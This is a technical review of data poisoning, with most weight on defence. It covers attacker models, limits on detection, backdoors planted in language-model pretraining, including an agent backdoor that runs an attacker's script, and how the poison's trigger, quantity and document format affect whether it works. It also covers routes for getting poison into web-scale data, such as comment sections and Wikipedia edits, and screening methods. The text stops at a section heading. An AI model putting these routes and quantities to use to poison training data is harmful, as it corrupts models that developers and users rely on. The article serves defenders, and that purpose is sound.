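# Detecting Poisoned Training Data and Working Out the Attacker's Goals and Knowledge

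## What data poisoning is and how an attacker is described

Data poisoning is the falsification of training data to make a machine-learning model trained on it behave as an attacker wants. The attacker adds false records to the genuine ones, and a model that somebody else trains on the mixture learns the planted behaviour through ordinary training, so the attacker needs no access to the finished model. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly.

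Data poisoning is older than modern neural networks. NIST dates the first known attack, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Poisoning has also happened outside laboratories. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of some fifteen years of poisoning research, mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from the users it talked to, and a group of extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

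### How false records change a model

Training data is a collection of records, each typically pairing an input with the answer the model should give, such as an email with the label "spam", a photograph with the label "stop sign", or a stretch of text with the word that comes next. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how far its answer is from the recorded one. Training adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over all the records as small as the training program can. False records count toward this total in the same way as true ones. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) starts its early taxonomy of attacks from this minimisation and the usual assumption that future data will look like the training data.

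Suppose a toy model gives the same number as its answer to everything, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the recorded value. The total loss is smallest when the number is the average of the records. Ninety-nine genuine records with the value 10 produce a model that answers 10. Adding one false record with the value 1,010 moves the answer to 20. If the data pipeline rejects anything above 20, one false record can raise the answer to at most 10.1. The shift always equals the poisoned fraction times the distance between the poisoned average and the clean one. The attacker can therefore increase the shift by adding more false records or by giving them more extreme values, but either makes the poison easier to find.

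Some parts of real models are easier to shift than an average. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an example in SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that scores every word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. Common words have stable scores because the filter has seen them in so many messages. A rare word has occurred in only a handful, so a few attack emails can change its score sharply. The next legitimate email will very likely contain several rare words, though probably not any particular one. The researchers therefore tried messages containing a whole dictionary, and once the filter had trained on these as spam, it began to block ordinary mail. False records can thus be a tiny share of the whole training set but a large share of the records that affect a given output.

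How easily a defender can spot a poisoned record depends partly on whether the attacker changed the label or the input. In a label-flip attack, the attacker leaves the input alone and changes the label, so that a photograph of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the two together can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the input, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the label stays correct, so a reviewer who checks every label will pass the record. NIST cites malware detection as a field where this situation arises naturally, because attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but the labels come from external methods such as antivirus signatures. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than backdoors with false labels.

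Attackers can also be described by whether they add records or change existing ones. Huang and colleagues distinguish an insertion model, in which the attacker adds a limited number of records with any content, from an alteration model, in which the attacker can change any or all of the existing records, but each only slightly. The SpamBayes attacker inserts messages, and their labels are in a sense correct, because a user who receives a page of random words will call it spam. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, observe that an attacker could also poison a model by removing content or whole records, and that researchers have hardly studied this.

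### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The usual notation, slightly lightened here from that of Cinà and colleagues, is this:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $D$ | the clean records |
| $D_p$ | the poisoned records |
| $D' = D \cup D_p$ | the training set the defender actually has, clean and poisoned together |
| $p$ | the poisoned fraction: the number of records in $D_p$ divided by the number in $D'$ |
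| $\theta$ | the model's parameters; $\theta^\star$ stands for their values after training |
| $L(S, \theta)$ | the total loss, over a set of records $S$, of the model with parameters $\theta$ |
| $\Delta$ | all the poisoned sets the attacker is able to produce |
| $V$ | clean records kept out of training, for testing |
| $V_t$ | the targets, each paired with the answer the attacker wants |
| $G$ | the attacker's gain, a number that rises as the trained model comes closer to the attacker's wishes |

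With these symbols, poisoning is one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Delta} \; G(\theta^\star) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

The right-hand part is the defender's ordinary training, which finds the parameters with the least total loss on the whole training set. (The sign $\in$ allows for several sets of parameters that do equally well.) In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the poisoned set, from those within reach, that leads the defender's training to the model most useful to the attacker.

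If the attacker wants the model to fail in general, the gain is the loss on clean test records, $G = L(V, \theta^\star)$. If the attacker wants only a few particular mistakes, the gain is $G = -\left[L(V, \theta^\star) + L(V_t, \theta^\star)\right]$. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs to avoid suspicion, and the second moves it towards the attacker's chosen answers on the targets. The set $\Delta$ represents the attacker's practical limits. If the attacker can only make small changes to existing inputs, each poisoned record has the form $(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i')$, where $x_i$ is the original input, $\delta_i$ is a change no larger than some bound $\epsilon$, and $y_i'$ is the label. In a clean-label attack, $y_i'$ equals the true label $y_i$.

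Exact solutions are rare in practice. Each change to $D_p$ changes $\theta^\star$, so in principle the attacker must retrain the model for every candidate, and Cinà and colleagues report that the early two-level methods needed too much computation for deep networks. Some later attacks use approximations. Others skip the optimisation and stamp a fixed pattern on the poisoned inputs, which takes little computation but, according to the survey, may work less well and be easier to detect. The formula therefore describes the attacker's goal, but a defender should not use it to predict what the poisoned records will look like.

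### Goal, knowledge and capability

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes: whether the attacker influences training or only probes a finished system, whether the attack affects particular inputs or a broad class of them, and whether it lets bad inputs through or makes the system unusable. Huang and colleagues kept these axes, added loss of privacy as a kind of harm, and discussed in detail what the attacker can do and know. Cinà and colleagues organize the same material by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and NIST uses nearly the same division. In the formula, the goal is $G$ and the capability is $\Delta$. The attacker's knowledge determines how well they can predict $\theta^\star$, which depends on the clean data, the model and the training method.

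An attacker with an availability goal wants to make the model perform worse overall. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, the spammer wants the filter to block so much real mail that the user switches it off and then sees the spammer's advertisements.

A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves it working normally on the rest. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a street-sign classifier that mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign but classifies all the others correctly. Another example is the "focused" attack on SpamBayes, in which the attacker guesses words from one expected email so that the filter will block that email. Huang and colleagues classify this as a targeted availability attack because they treat the breadth of the harm separately from its kind. In later usage, "availability" mostly refers only to general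 damage.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a poisoned classifier reads stop signs correctly unless they carry a certain sticker, in which case it labels them as speed limit signs. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control data both in training, to plant the trigger, and in use, to present it. A few poisoned records can be enough because, if the sticker appears in no clean photograph, no clean record directly contradicts the false association. For the same reason, a test on $V$ will not reveal the backdoor.

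These categories come from work on classifiers, where every answer is either the right label or a wrong one. Fendley and colleagues argue that the categories fit language models badly, because a language model produces text and the attacker may care about some property of that text. They propose describing such goals with a function that checks the output for the property, for instance whether it contains an insult. This covers steering attacks, which shift a model's opinions, recommendations or claims. For example, a chatbot might give slanted answers whenever the conversation turns to a political issue. The attacker may not need to add anything to the input, since the topic acts as the trigger.

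When they wrote, Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack aimed at violating privacy. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one in which poisoned records lead a language model to reveal secrets from other people's training records that the attacker has never seen. The attack recovered up to 86% of the secrets, even though the attacker could only contribute data.

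Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives the worst case. NIST's definition includes the adaptive attacker, who also knows which defences are in place. A black-box attacker has little or no information about the system, but can still flip labels without knowing whether it will work. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. They may know the model's design but not its parameters, or have data that resembles the training set. They commonly build a substitute model, work out the poison on that, and rely on it also working on the real one. Cinà and colleagues also consider knowledge of the test inputs, because an attack made for one photograph may fail on another photograph of the same thing.

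Huang and colleagues measured how much partial knowledge helps an attacker poison a detector that learns the normal traffic of a backbone network and flags deviations. The attacker adds junk traffic during training so that a later flood along the same route will look normal. The weakest attacker adds it at random. A locally informed attacker sees the traffic at one entry point and, by raising the average load on the links by 10%, increases the share of floods that go undetected from 3.67% to 28%. The researchers also modelled an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Nobody could know this, but they included the case to find the upper limit of the method.

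An attacker's capability covers which records they can reach, how many, and how far they can change each one. Research settings can assume more capability than most attackers have. Cinà and colleagues count anything up to a tenth of the training set as a small amount of poison, but a tenth of a web-scale text collection is more than most attackers could hope to write. The application also limits what an attacker can change. An email's sender controls every word of the message but not the route it takes or all the information that mail servers add. The simulated attacker on the backbone network could add traffic but could not delay or remove anyone else's. Capability also depends on time. When a system retrains every week, the attacker can begin with a little junk traffic and add slightly more each week, so that each new version of the detector has already been trained on the previous week's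 junk. Huang and colleagues call this the Boiling Frog method. In their simulation, weekly increases of 5% or 15% raised the miss rate significantly within a few weeks, while slower schedules took many weeks and were harder to notice.

An attacker who runs the whole training process for a customer can tamper with more than the data, so this case is closer to model poisoning. It can still leave the same kind of backdoor as data poisoning, and the customer may never see the training records that produced it.

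### Where "machine-centric" comes from

Poisoning researchers rarely use the word "machine-centric". It comes from a neighbouring field that began with Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. DARPA hoped to learn about attackers from their attacks. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2020) reported that the call for proposals sought, in a first phase, algorithms that identify the "toolchain" behind an attack, the set of tools and steps that produced it, and in a second, large databases of such toolchains. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reports DARPA's reasoning that a lightly modified public tool suggests an attacker with enough skill to modify it, while a method unrelated to anything known may point to a highly skilled attacker with considerable resources.

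DARPA's programme page, *RED*, describes machine-learning systems as open to deception "at training time and when deployed", and people as open to deception by falsified images, video, audio and text. Building on this distinction, a 2023 tutorial at the computer-vision conference CVPR, *Reverse Engineering of Deception (RED)*, contrasted "machine-centric" deception, which fools models, with "human-centric" deception, which fools human judgement. Yao, Guo and colleagues (2024) organised their monograph, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks*, around the same two categories. For machine-centric attacks, they aim to go beyond defence and infer the adversary's identity, objectives and knowledge.

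DARPA's description of the subject clearly includes poisoning, but the monograph's two machine-centric chapters cover images whose pixels an attacker has altered to make an already trained model misclassify them. One chapter reconstructs the alteration, and the other infers which model the attacker used to compute it. The field has widened since then, and a doctoral thesis by Yao, the lead author, counts backdoor attacks among the deceptions. But the methods need further work before they can be applied to poisoned training data, because the investigator must first find the false records among perhaps millions of others, rather than starting with the altered image in hand. The effect of those records has also passed through all of training before anyone can observe it, whereas an altered image acts on a model whose parameters are already fixed.

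### Three separate questions

Because of that difference, it is useful to separate three things a defender may want to find out. The first is whether the data is poisoned at all, that is, whether $D_p$ is non-empty. An availability attack is often noticeable because, as NIST remarks, it lowers the ordinary measures of performance. However, a fall in accuracy does not show which records are poisoned, and a targeted attack or a backdoor may not cause one.

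Identifying the poisoned records is harder. The defender must divide $D'$ into the clean records $D$ and the poisoned records $D_p$, and may miss poisoned records or discard clean ones. A defender who divides the data well can delete the poisoned records and retrain the model without learning who inserted them. If the defender removes only some of them, those that remain may be enough to preserve a backdoor.

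The question of what the attacker wanted and knew concerns $G$, $\Delta$ and the information behind the attack. Barreno and colleagues noted that a defender who detects an attack learns something about the adversary's capabilities and can use it to revise the defences. The question can remain open after the other two are settled, since different attackers may leave identical evidence, as Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) prove in *SHERLOC* for attacks on simple deployed models.

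## Deciding which attacker to plan for

No detector can find every kind of poison in realistic data, so the defender has to choose an attacker to plan for. This means guessing in advance what the attacker wants and how they work. The choice determines what the poisoned records should look like and which checks might find them.

### Why a detector needs assumptions

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) model detection as a game in which a coin toss decides whether a training set of $N$ records is entirely clean or contains a fraction $p$ of backdoored ones, and the detector has to tell which. Blind guessing is wrong half the time. They look for a detector whose error rate is at most $\alpha$ for any clean data and any attack, as long as clean and backdoored records overlap by no more than $\beta$. An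 overlap of 0 means that no backdoored record could also occur as a clean one, and an overlap of 1 means that the two kinds have the same distribution.

If the number of possible records is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error rate below one half when it has only the trained model and some extra clean records. The same is true if it has the training set and the extra records, or even the exact probability distribution of clean data, which no real defender has. Collecting more clean records cannot help, because the exact distribution already contains any information they could add. The result no longer holds if the detector also knows the attack, meaning it has the distribution of the backdoored records.

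If there are only $K$ possible records, the guarantee requires a training set of roughly

$$N \;\ge\; \sqrt{\beta K \ln \frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

For a 10% error rate and an overlap of 0.001, the bound is about ten records for Iris (a small table of flower measurements), about a billion for Adult (a table of census data), and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of tiny colour photographs).

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean records are equally likely to be any of the $K$ possibilities, and the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of them. Each poisoned record could then also appear in clean data. The only sign of the attack is that records repeat slightly more often than they would in clean data, and a sample much smaller than the square root of the secret set's size contains hardly any repeats.

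$K$ counts every possible arrangement of pixels, and nearly all of those are noise that no camera would produce. The theorem covers the worst combination of clean data and attack, so $10^{3697}$ is not an estimate of how many photographs a real defender needs. Detection remains possible if there are few possible records, or if the overlap is zero and the defender knows exactly what clean data looks like. Pichler and colleagues point to detectors that work in particular settings. They advise defenders to state their assumptions about the attacker openly, and to assume that the attacker can adapt to the detector but the detector cannot adapt to the attacker.

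One helpful assumption is that the attacker can only supply data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, summarises cryptographic work on backdoors that no efficient auditor can find by inspecting a model's parameters, but in those constructions the attacker sets the parameters directly. An attacker who can only supply data has to rely on the model learning the trigger from examples, and Khilar cites an argument that triggers too hard to learn cannot be planted this way.

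Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reach a similar conclusion about assumptions using photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a picture contained a hat. This is a working backdoor, yet hats occur in ordinary photographs and every label is true. The same can happen without an attacker. Pasting a tennis ball into a picture can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that deer antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

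The planted hat and the natural tennis ball differ in who put the records there and why, and pixels and labels do not reveal that. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, and they find four common ones:

- Poisoned records stand apart from clean ones in the model's representations. An attacker who knows this can make them blend in.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch. The hat does not.
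- Poisoned records do not help the model on clean data. Some clean-label attacks use records that do.
- Common features alone are enough for good accuracy, so the training program can safely limit the effect of any small group of records. In real datasets, many useful features occur in only a few records.

An alternative assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on records with some feature when $k$ other records with that feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the effect of adding one more such record. The reasoning is that an effective backdoor must have a large effect somewhere, and that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor.

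To test this, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks and scored how well feature strength separated poisoned from clean records, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Seven attacks scored between 97.0 and 99.9. The eighth, which poisoned 5% of the records, scored 60.9. Half of its poison was enough to teach the backdoor completely, so one more poisoned record made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. When the models were trained on 30% of the data instead, the score rose to 99.3. So even though this assumption follows from the attack's success, relying on it requires a rough guess of how much poison there is.

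The hat example is about what counts as a backdoor, and it does not show that detection must fail. A defender may know where records came from, have a trusted clean set, or have good reason to expect a certain kind of trigger. Flagging a natural feature such as the tennis ball can also be useful, since anyone can exploit it.

### What happens when the attacker knows less

"White-box" and "black-box" are rather coarse descriptions of an attacker. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) uses four dimensions: features, algorithms, instances and leverage. The first three describe what the attacker knows, and leverage describes what they can change.

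The researchers built a targeted clean-label attack called StingRay to measure the effect of each dimension. It starts from records that already have the label the attacker wants and makes them slightly more like the target. When the attacker had full knowledge, StingRay changed the target's label in 70% of attempts on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and in 50% of attempts on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps.

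An attacker may know only some of the features, or properties, that the model uses. Keeping features secret did the most to protect the malware detector. An attacker who knew a fifth of its 545,333 features succeeded in 3% of attempts, and one who knew three fifths succeeded in 12%. Both would have greatly overestimated their success, because the attack appeared to work in nearly 80% of cases on their own substitute models. The image classifier gained much less from secrecy. Hiding 39% of each picture, always at the edges, left the attack with a 63% success rate, and hiding 66% left it with a 71% success rate.

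**Knowledge of algorithms** means knowing the type of model and its settings. When the attacker didn't know these exactly, the success rate against the malware detector fell to 33% to 35%. For images it was 65% to 67%, so keeping the network's design secret helped very little.

Planning for an attacker includes deciding how much of the training set they have. Attackers who knew a tenth of the malware training set succeeded in 27% of attempts, and those who collected separate apps from the same population succeeded in 21% to 29%. The corresponding image attacks succeeded in 62% to 69%.

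**Leverage** is the set of features the attacker can alter. Android apps have a file that lists their permissions and components. An attacker who could change only the features drawn from this file, about 40% of the total, succeeded in 32% of attempts. When the same attacker also knew no more than a tenth of the training set, the rate fell to between 12% and 16%. In a system that predicts which organisations will suffer data breaches, limiting leverage cut the success rate from 63% to 5%. Restricting which pixels the attacker could change did not protect the image classifier. The success rate was 70% to 78%, and the apparent increase may be chance because each test had only a hundred targets.

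For data like the malware features, a defender can therefore benefit somewhat from keeping features secret and drawing them from independent sources. For images, it is safer to assume the attacker knows nearly everything. The models were small by current standards and the attack was targeted, so defenders should not apply the percentages to backdoors or language models.

### Counts and fractions

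How much poison the defender should expect depends on the attacker's goal. For some goals, success depends on the fraction of records that are poisoned, and for others it depends more on the absolute number. The difference comes from how many clean records train the model to do the opposite of what the attacker wants.

Nearly all availability attacks need many poisoned records, because the poison has to outweigh the clean data. In the toy average, for example, the shift was proportional to the poisoned fraction. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, therefore set the attacker's budget as a fraction of the training set, and their method produces tens of thousands of poisoned records at once. They also report that attackers who know only the training data often fail against deep networks, for example when they just flip labels.

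In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) examined general damage to language models during pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used larger poisoned fractions than backdoor studies do and measured the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. The increase $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned fraction $p$, $\Delta \approx C\,p^{a}$, with a non-integer exponent $a$ that changed with model size and training time.

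This was unexpected, because a simple argument gives $a = 2$. The best parameters for clean data minimize the loss. A little poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to $p$, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues show that fractional exponents can arise if rare, extreme records carry much of the information and training limits their effect. In their solvable model, $q$ describes how quickly records become rarer as they become more extreme. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and $2 - 2/q$ if there is far more data than parameters.

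The exponent determines how much an imperfect filter helps a defender. If a filter removes 90% of the poison, the damage falls by a factor of 100 when the exponent is 2. With $q = 3$, the two formulas give exponents of 0.6 and 1.33, so the damage falls by a factor of about 4 or 22. The researchers only hypothesize a link between their model and real language models.

A backdoor can work even when the clean data, which lacks the trigger, far outnumbers the poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor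 failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The pattern held in other settings. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records barely changed the attack's success. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch languages. The planted behaviours were all simple, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The section on screening text covers an exception in which the poisoned fraction determines whether the attack succeeds.

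Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test whether a backdoor survives later training, and they used a more harmful behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a file path containing an AI company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. In the largest model, this trigger produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The figures for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked for only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Scores on general benchmarks were almost identical with and without the poison.

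This attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents, with about 500,000 at the 0.1% poisoning rate. With 2,500, the rare-string trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their fraction of the training data mattered. But it does suggest that 250 is too low to use for every backdoor.

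Steering attacks probably fall in between, depending on how much genuine text there is on the topic. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added invented questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. With poison at 0.001% of tokens, the model's preference for the promoted company rose by 3 percentage points in a 65-million-parameter model and by 11 in a 1.3-billion-parameter one. The larger model trained on twenty times as much text, so the same fraction amounted to about 520,000 poisoned tokens instead of 26,000. When the small model's training data contained about 260,000 poisoned tokens, its preference shifted by 9.5 points.

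The effect therefore seems to depend more on the number of poisoned records than on their share of the training data, although larger models may also learn more from each record. There may be few web pages that compare these companies on these points, and a model's answers on a heavily discussed topic would be harder to shift. Fine-tuning on clean data also removed most of the effect. In the largest model, it reduced the shift at the highest poison rate from 19 points to 2.6.

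### How poison gets into web-scale data

Researchers can add any number of documents to the training data in their own experiments, but a real attacker has to find a way to get documents into someone else's. Graf and colleagues summarise work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on how this could happen with web-scale datasets. Some of these datasets distribute web addresses instead of content, so an attacker can buy expired addresses and put new content there. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini team's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, equal to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

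That would be enough for the 0.1% in the agent experiment, but the estimate depends heavily on the dataset. It implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma's tokens. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. Tokens and documents are different measures, but a defender should recalculate the estimate for the data actually in use.

Graf and colleagues looked at a route that reaches many more sites, public comment sections. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a training set:

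$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

Of 181,857 pages from the web archive Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced existing comments in the stored pages with poison, rather than posting on live websites, and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for basic quality rules, English and overall quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13% of all the pages.

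At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, which is feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. A comment planted on a crawled page has about a 4% chance of inclusion. The estimate may be too high, because websites can block automated posts in ways that a stored page does not show, and other developers use different filters. Online advertisements were not a viable route, because the crawled text does not include their content.

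By the same calculation, the agent backdoor looks much harder to plant through comments. An attacker would have to try to comment on about 370 million pages to get 500,000 documents into the data, even if a short comment worked as well as a whole document. Getting 2,500 documents in would take attempts on about 1.9 million pages.

An attacker's goal also affects whether the poison survives. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Hu and colleagues found that documents describing the planted rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation chat transcripts, at 92.7% against 3.2%. The prose documents also have no unusual format for a filter to catch.

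### From the goal to the expected trace

Once the defender has considered the attacker's goal and a plausible entry route, they can ask how many poisoned records to expect, whether those records will cluster, whether their labels will look wrong, and whether the model's overall accuracy will fall.

An availability attack lowers accuracy and leaves a substantial fraction of poisoned records, which may be spread across the whole dataset. If the attacker flipped labels, many of these records will be mislabeled.

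Targeted attacks need far fewer records. StingRay used an average of 16 against the image classifier and 77 against the malware detector, and these models kept 97% and 99% of their previous performance. The poisoned records lie near the target, but to a defender who doesn't know the target, they look like any other group of similar records. Checking labels may not help either. Suciu and colleagues submitted altered apps to the antivirus service VirusTotal. Of the altered apps whose originals VirusTotal still rated harmless, it rated 89% harmless too.

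Backdoored records share a trigger, and they often form a cluster in the model's representations unless the attacker prevents it. Their labels may be correct or incorrect. The trigger is easy to overlook if it is an ordinary object or phrase. In a steering attack, there may be no labels to check, and the evidence is the same claim repeated across many documents.

| Goal | Knowledge needed | Expected trace | Suitable check |
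|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The training data, and usually the model and training method for deep networks | A substantial fraction of records, often scattered; labels may be wrong; overall accuracy falls | Accuracy on trusted data; trial training without suspect records |
| Targeted | The target, and a good idea of the features the model uses | Tens of records near the target; labels often correct; accuracy almost unchanged | Tracing the wrong output back to influential records |
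| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Little about the model | Hundreds of documents or more in language models; a shared pattern and often a cluster; labels true or false; clean accuracy unchanged | Searching for shared patterns and clusters; testing the model for triggers |
| Backdoor with an ordinary trigger | What will appear in the model's normal inputs | A link between a common feature and one answer or action; records look natural; clean accuracy unchanged | Measuring feature strength; checking sources; monitoring the model's actions |
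| Steering | The topic, and what text the filters accept | Similar claims across many documents; no labels to compare; general benchmarks unchanged | Comparing claims by topic and source; comparing answers with those of a trusted model |

A defender can use the source of the data to help decide which rows matter most. A company that buys labels from contractors has reason to look for false labels, while the operator of a malware detector that accepts files from the public should expect poison with correct labels. For text from the open web, backdoors and steering are the more plausible goals, because an attacker would struggle to supply enough text to make a large model worse overall. It is usually sensible to assume the attacker knows a lot, since published tools and similar data can make up for much of what they don't know. The number of records they can place is easier to limit, and a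 defender can estimate it from how the records enter the training data.

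## Screening records with statistics, trusted data and trial training

Once the defender has an attacker in mind, it makes sense to start searching for poisoned records with the checks that need the fewest resources. Looking up where the data came from needs no model, and simple statistics need little computing. Checks on a model's representations need a full training run, and the most demanding methods need many runs or a set of records that the defender knows to be clean.

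### Where the records came from

A record's provenance is the history of who supplied it, when, and what anyone has done to it since. To detect changes, the defender can compute a cryptographic hash when the record arrives and again just before training. A hash is a short string that is practically certain to differ if even one character of the record differs. The publisher of a dataset that lists web addresses can include a hash of each page, so that a mismatch reveals new text at an expired address. Mismatches also occur when a site's owner corrects a typo, so a defender who rejects every changed page will lose some good ones. A hash also does not protect against a record that was already false when it arrived.

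Comparing suppliers can reveal poison that is too sparse to notice in the whole dataset. Suppose ordinary carelessness makes 2% of the labels wrong in a dataset of 100,000 records. That is about 2,000 errors, and chance typically moves the total by about 44. If one supplier deliberately mislabels another 30 records, the change in the total will be too small to stand out. But if that supplier sent only 500 records, an audit of them will find about 40 errors instead of the usual 10, and chance typically moves that number by only about 3. An honest supplier can also have a high error rate because its records are hard to label, so a high rate justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack.

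This works only if the attacker's records come from one supplier or a few. An attacker with 30 accounts can submit one false record from each, and poison planted in comments on thousands of websites has no common supplier.

### Outliers and wrong labels

The next step is to look for unusual records. A filter gives each record an anomaly score and removes those with the highest scores. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) examined five common filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. In the table, $x$ is a record's input, $y$ is its label, and $\mu_y$ is the centre of its class (the average of all inputs with that label).

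| Filter | Anomaly score | Poison it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$ | Records far from the rest of their class in any direction |
| Slab | $\lvert (\mu_1 - \mu_{-1}) \cdot (x - \mu_y) \rvert$, the distance from the centre counted only along the line between the two class centres | Records shifted along the line that separates the classes |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | Isolated records |
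| Training loss | Loss on the record, for a model trained on all the data | Records the model cannot fit, including many with false labels |
| Subspace | Size of the part of $x$ that lies outside the few directions accounting for most of the data | Unusual combinations of features |

All five filters rely on poisoned records looking unusual. They also remove genuine but rare records, which may be the only examples of something the model needs to learn. In the experiments, the defender removed 5% of each class, so on a clean dataset every removed record would have been genuine.

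TRIM is similar to the loss filter but is designed for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. It fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. The defender has to specify how many records to keep, which requires knowing the poisoned fraction. In the toy average, where one false record among a hundred moved the answer from 10 to 20, a defender who tells TRIM to keep 99 records gets 10 again. If two of the hundred records are false and the defender still expects one, a false record stays in and the average is about 20. Overestimating the number of false records would be harmless here, but in real data it would remove useful genuine records.

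To find false labels, the defender can split the data into ten parts, train a model on nine, use it to predict the labels of the tenth, and repeat until every record has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. People then review the records whose labels differ from the predictions. This works against label-flip attacks if the false labels are few enough that the models still learn the correct ones. If an attacker has relabelled most pictures of one kind of truck, the models will learn the false label, and the check will flag the pictures that are still labelled correctly.

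Clean-label poison passes a review of this kind, but comparing each record with its nearest neighbours in a model's representations can sometimes catch it. In one type of targeted attack, the attacker alters a picture labelled "dog" so that it still looks like a dog to a person but the model represents it much like a particular fish. The picture's nearest neighbours are then mostly fish, and the defender removes it because its label disagrees with theirs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence against clean-label backdoors that builds on this idea. The check works only if clean records outnumber poisoned ones among the neighbours, so an attacker who can place enough poison around the target fish can defeat it.

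### An attacker who knows the filters

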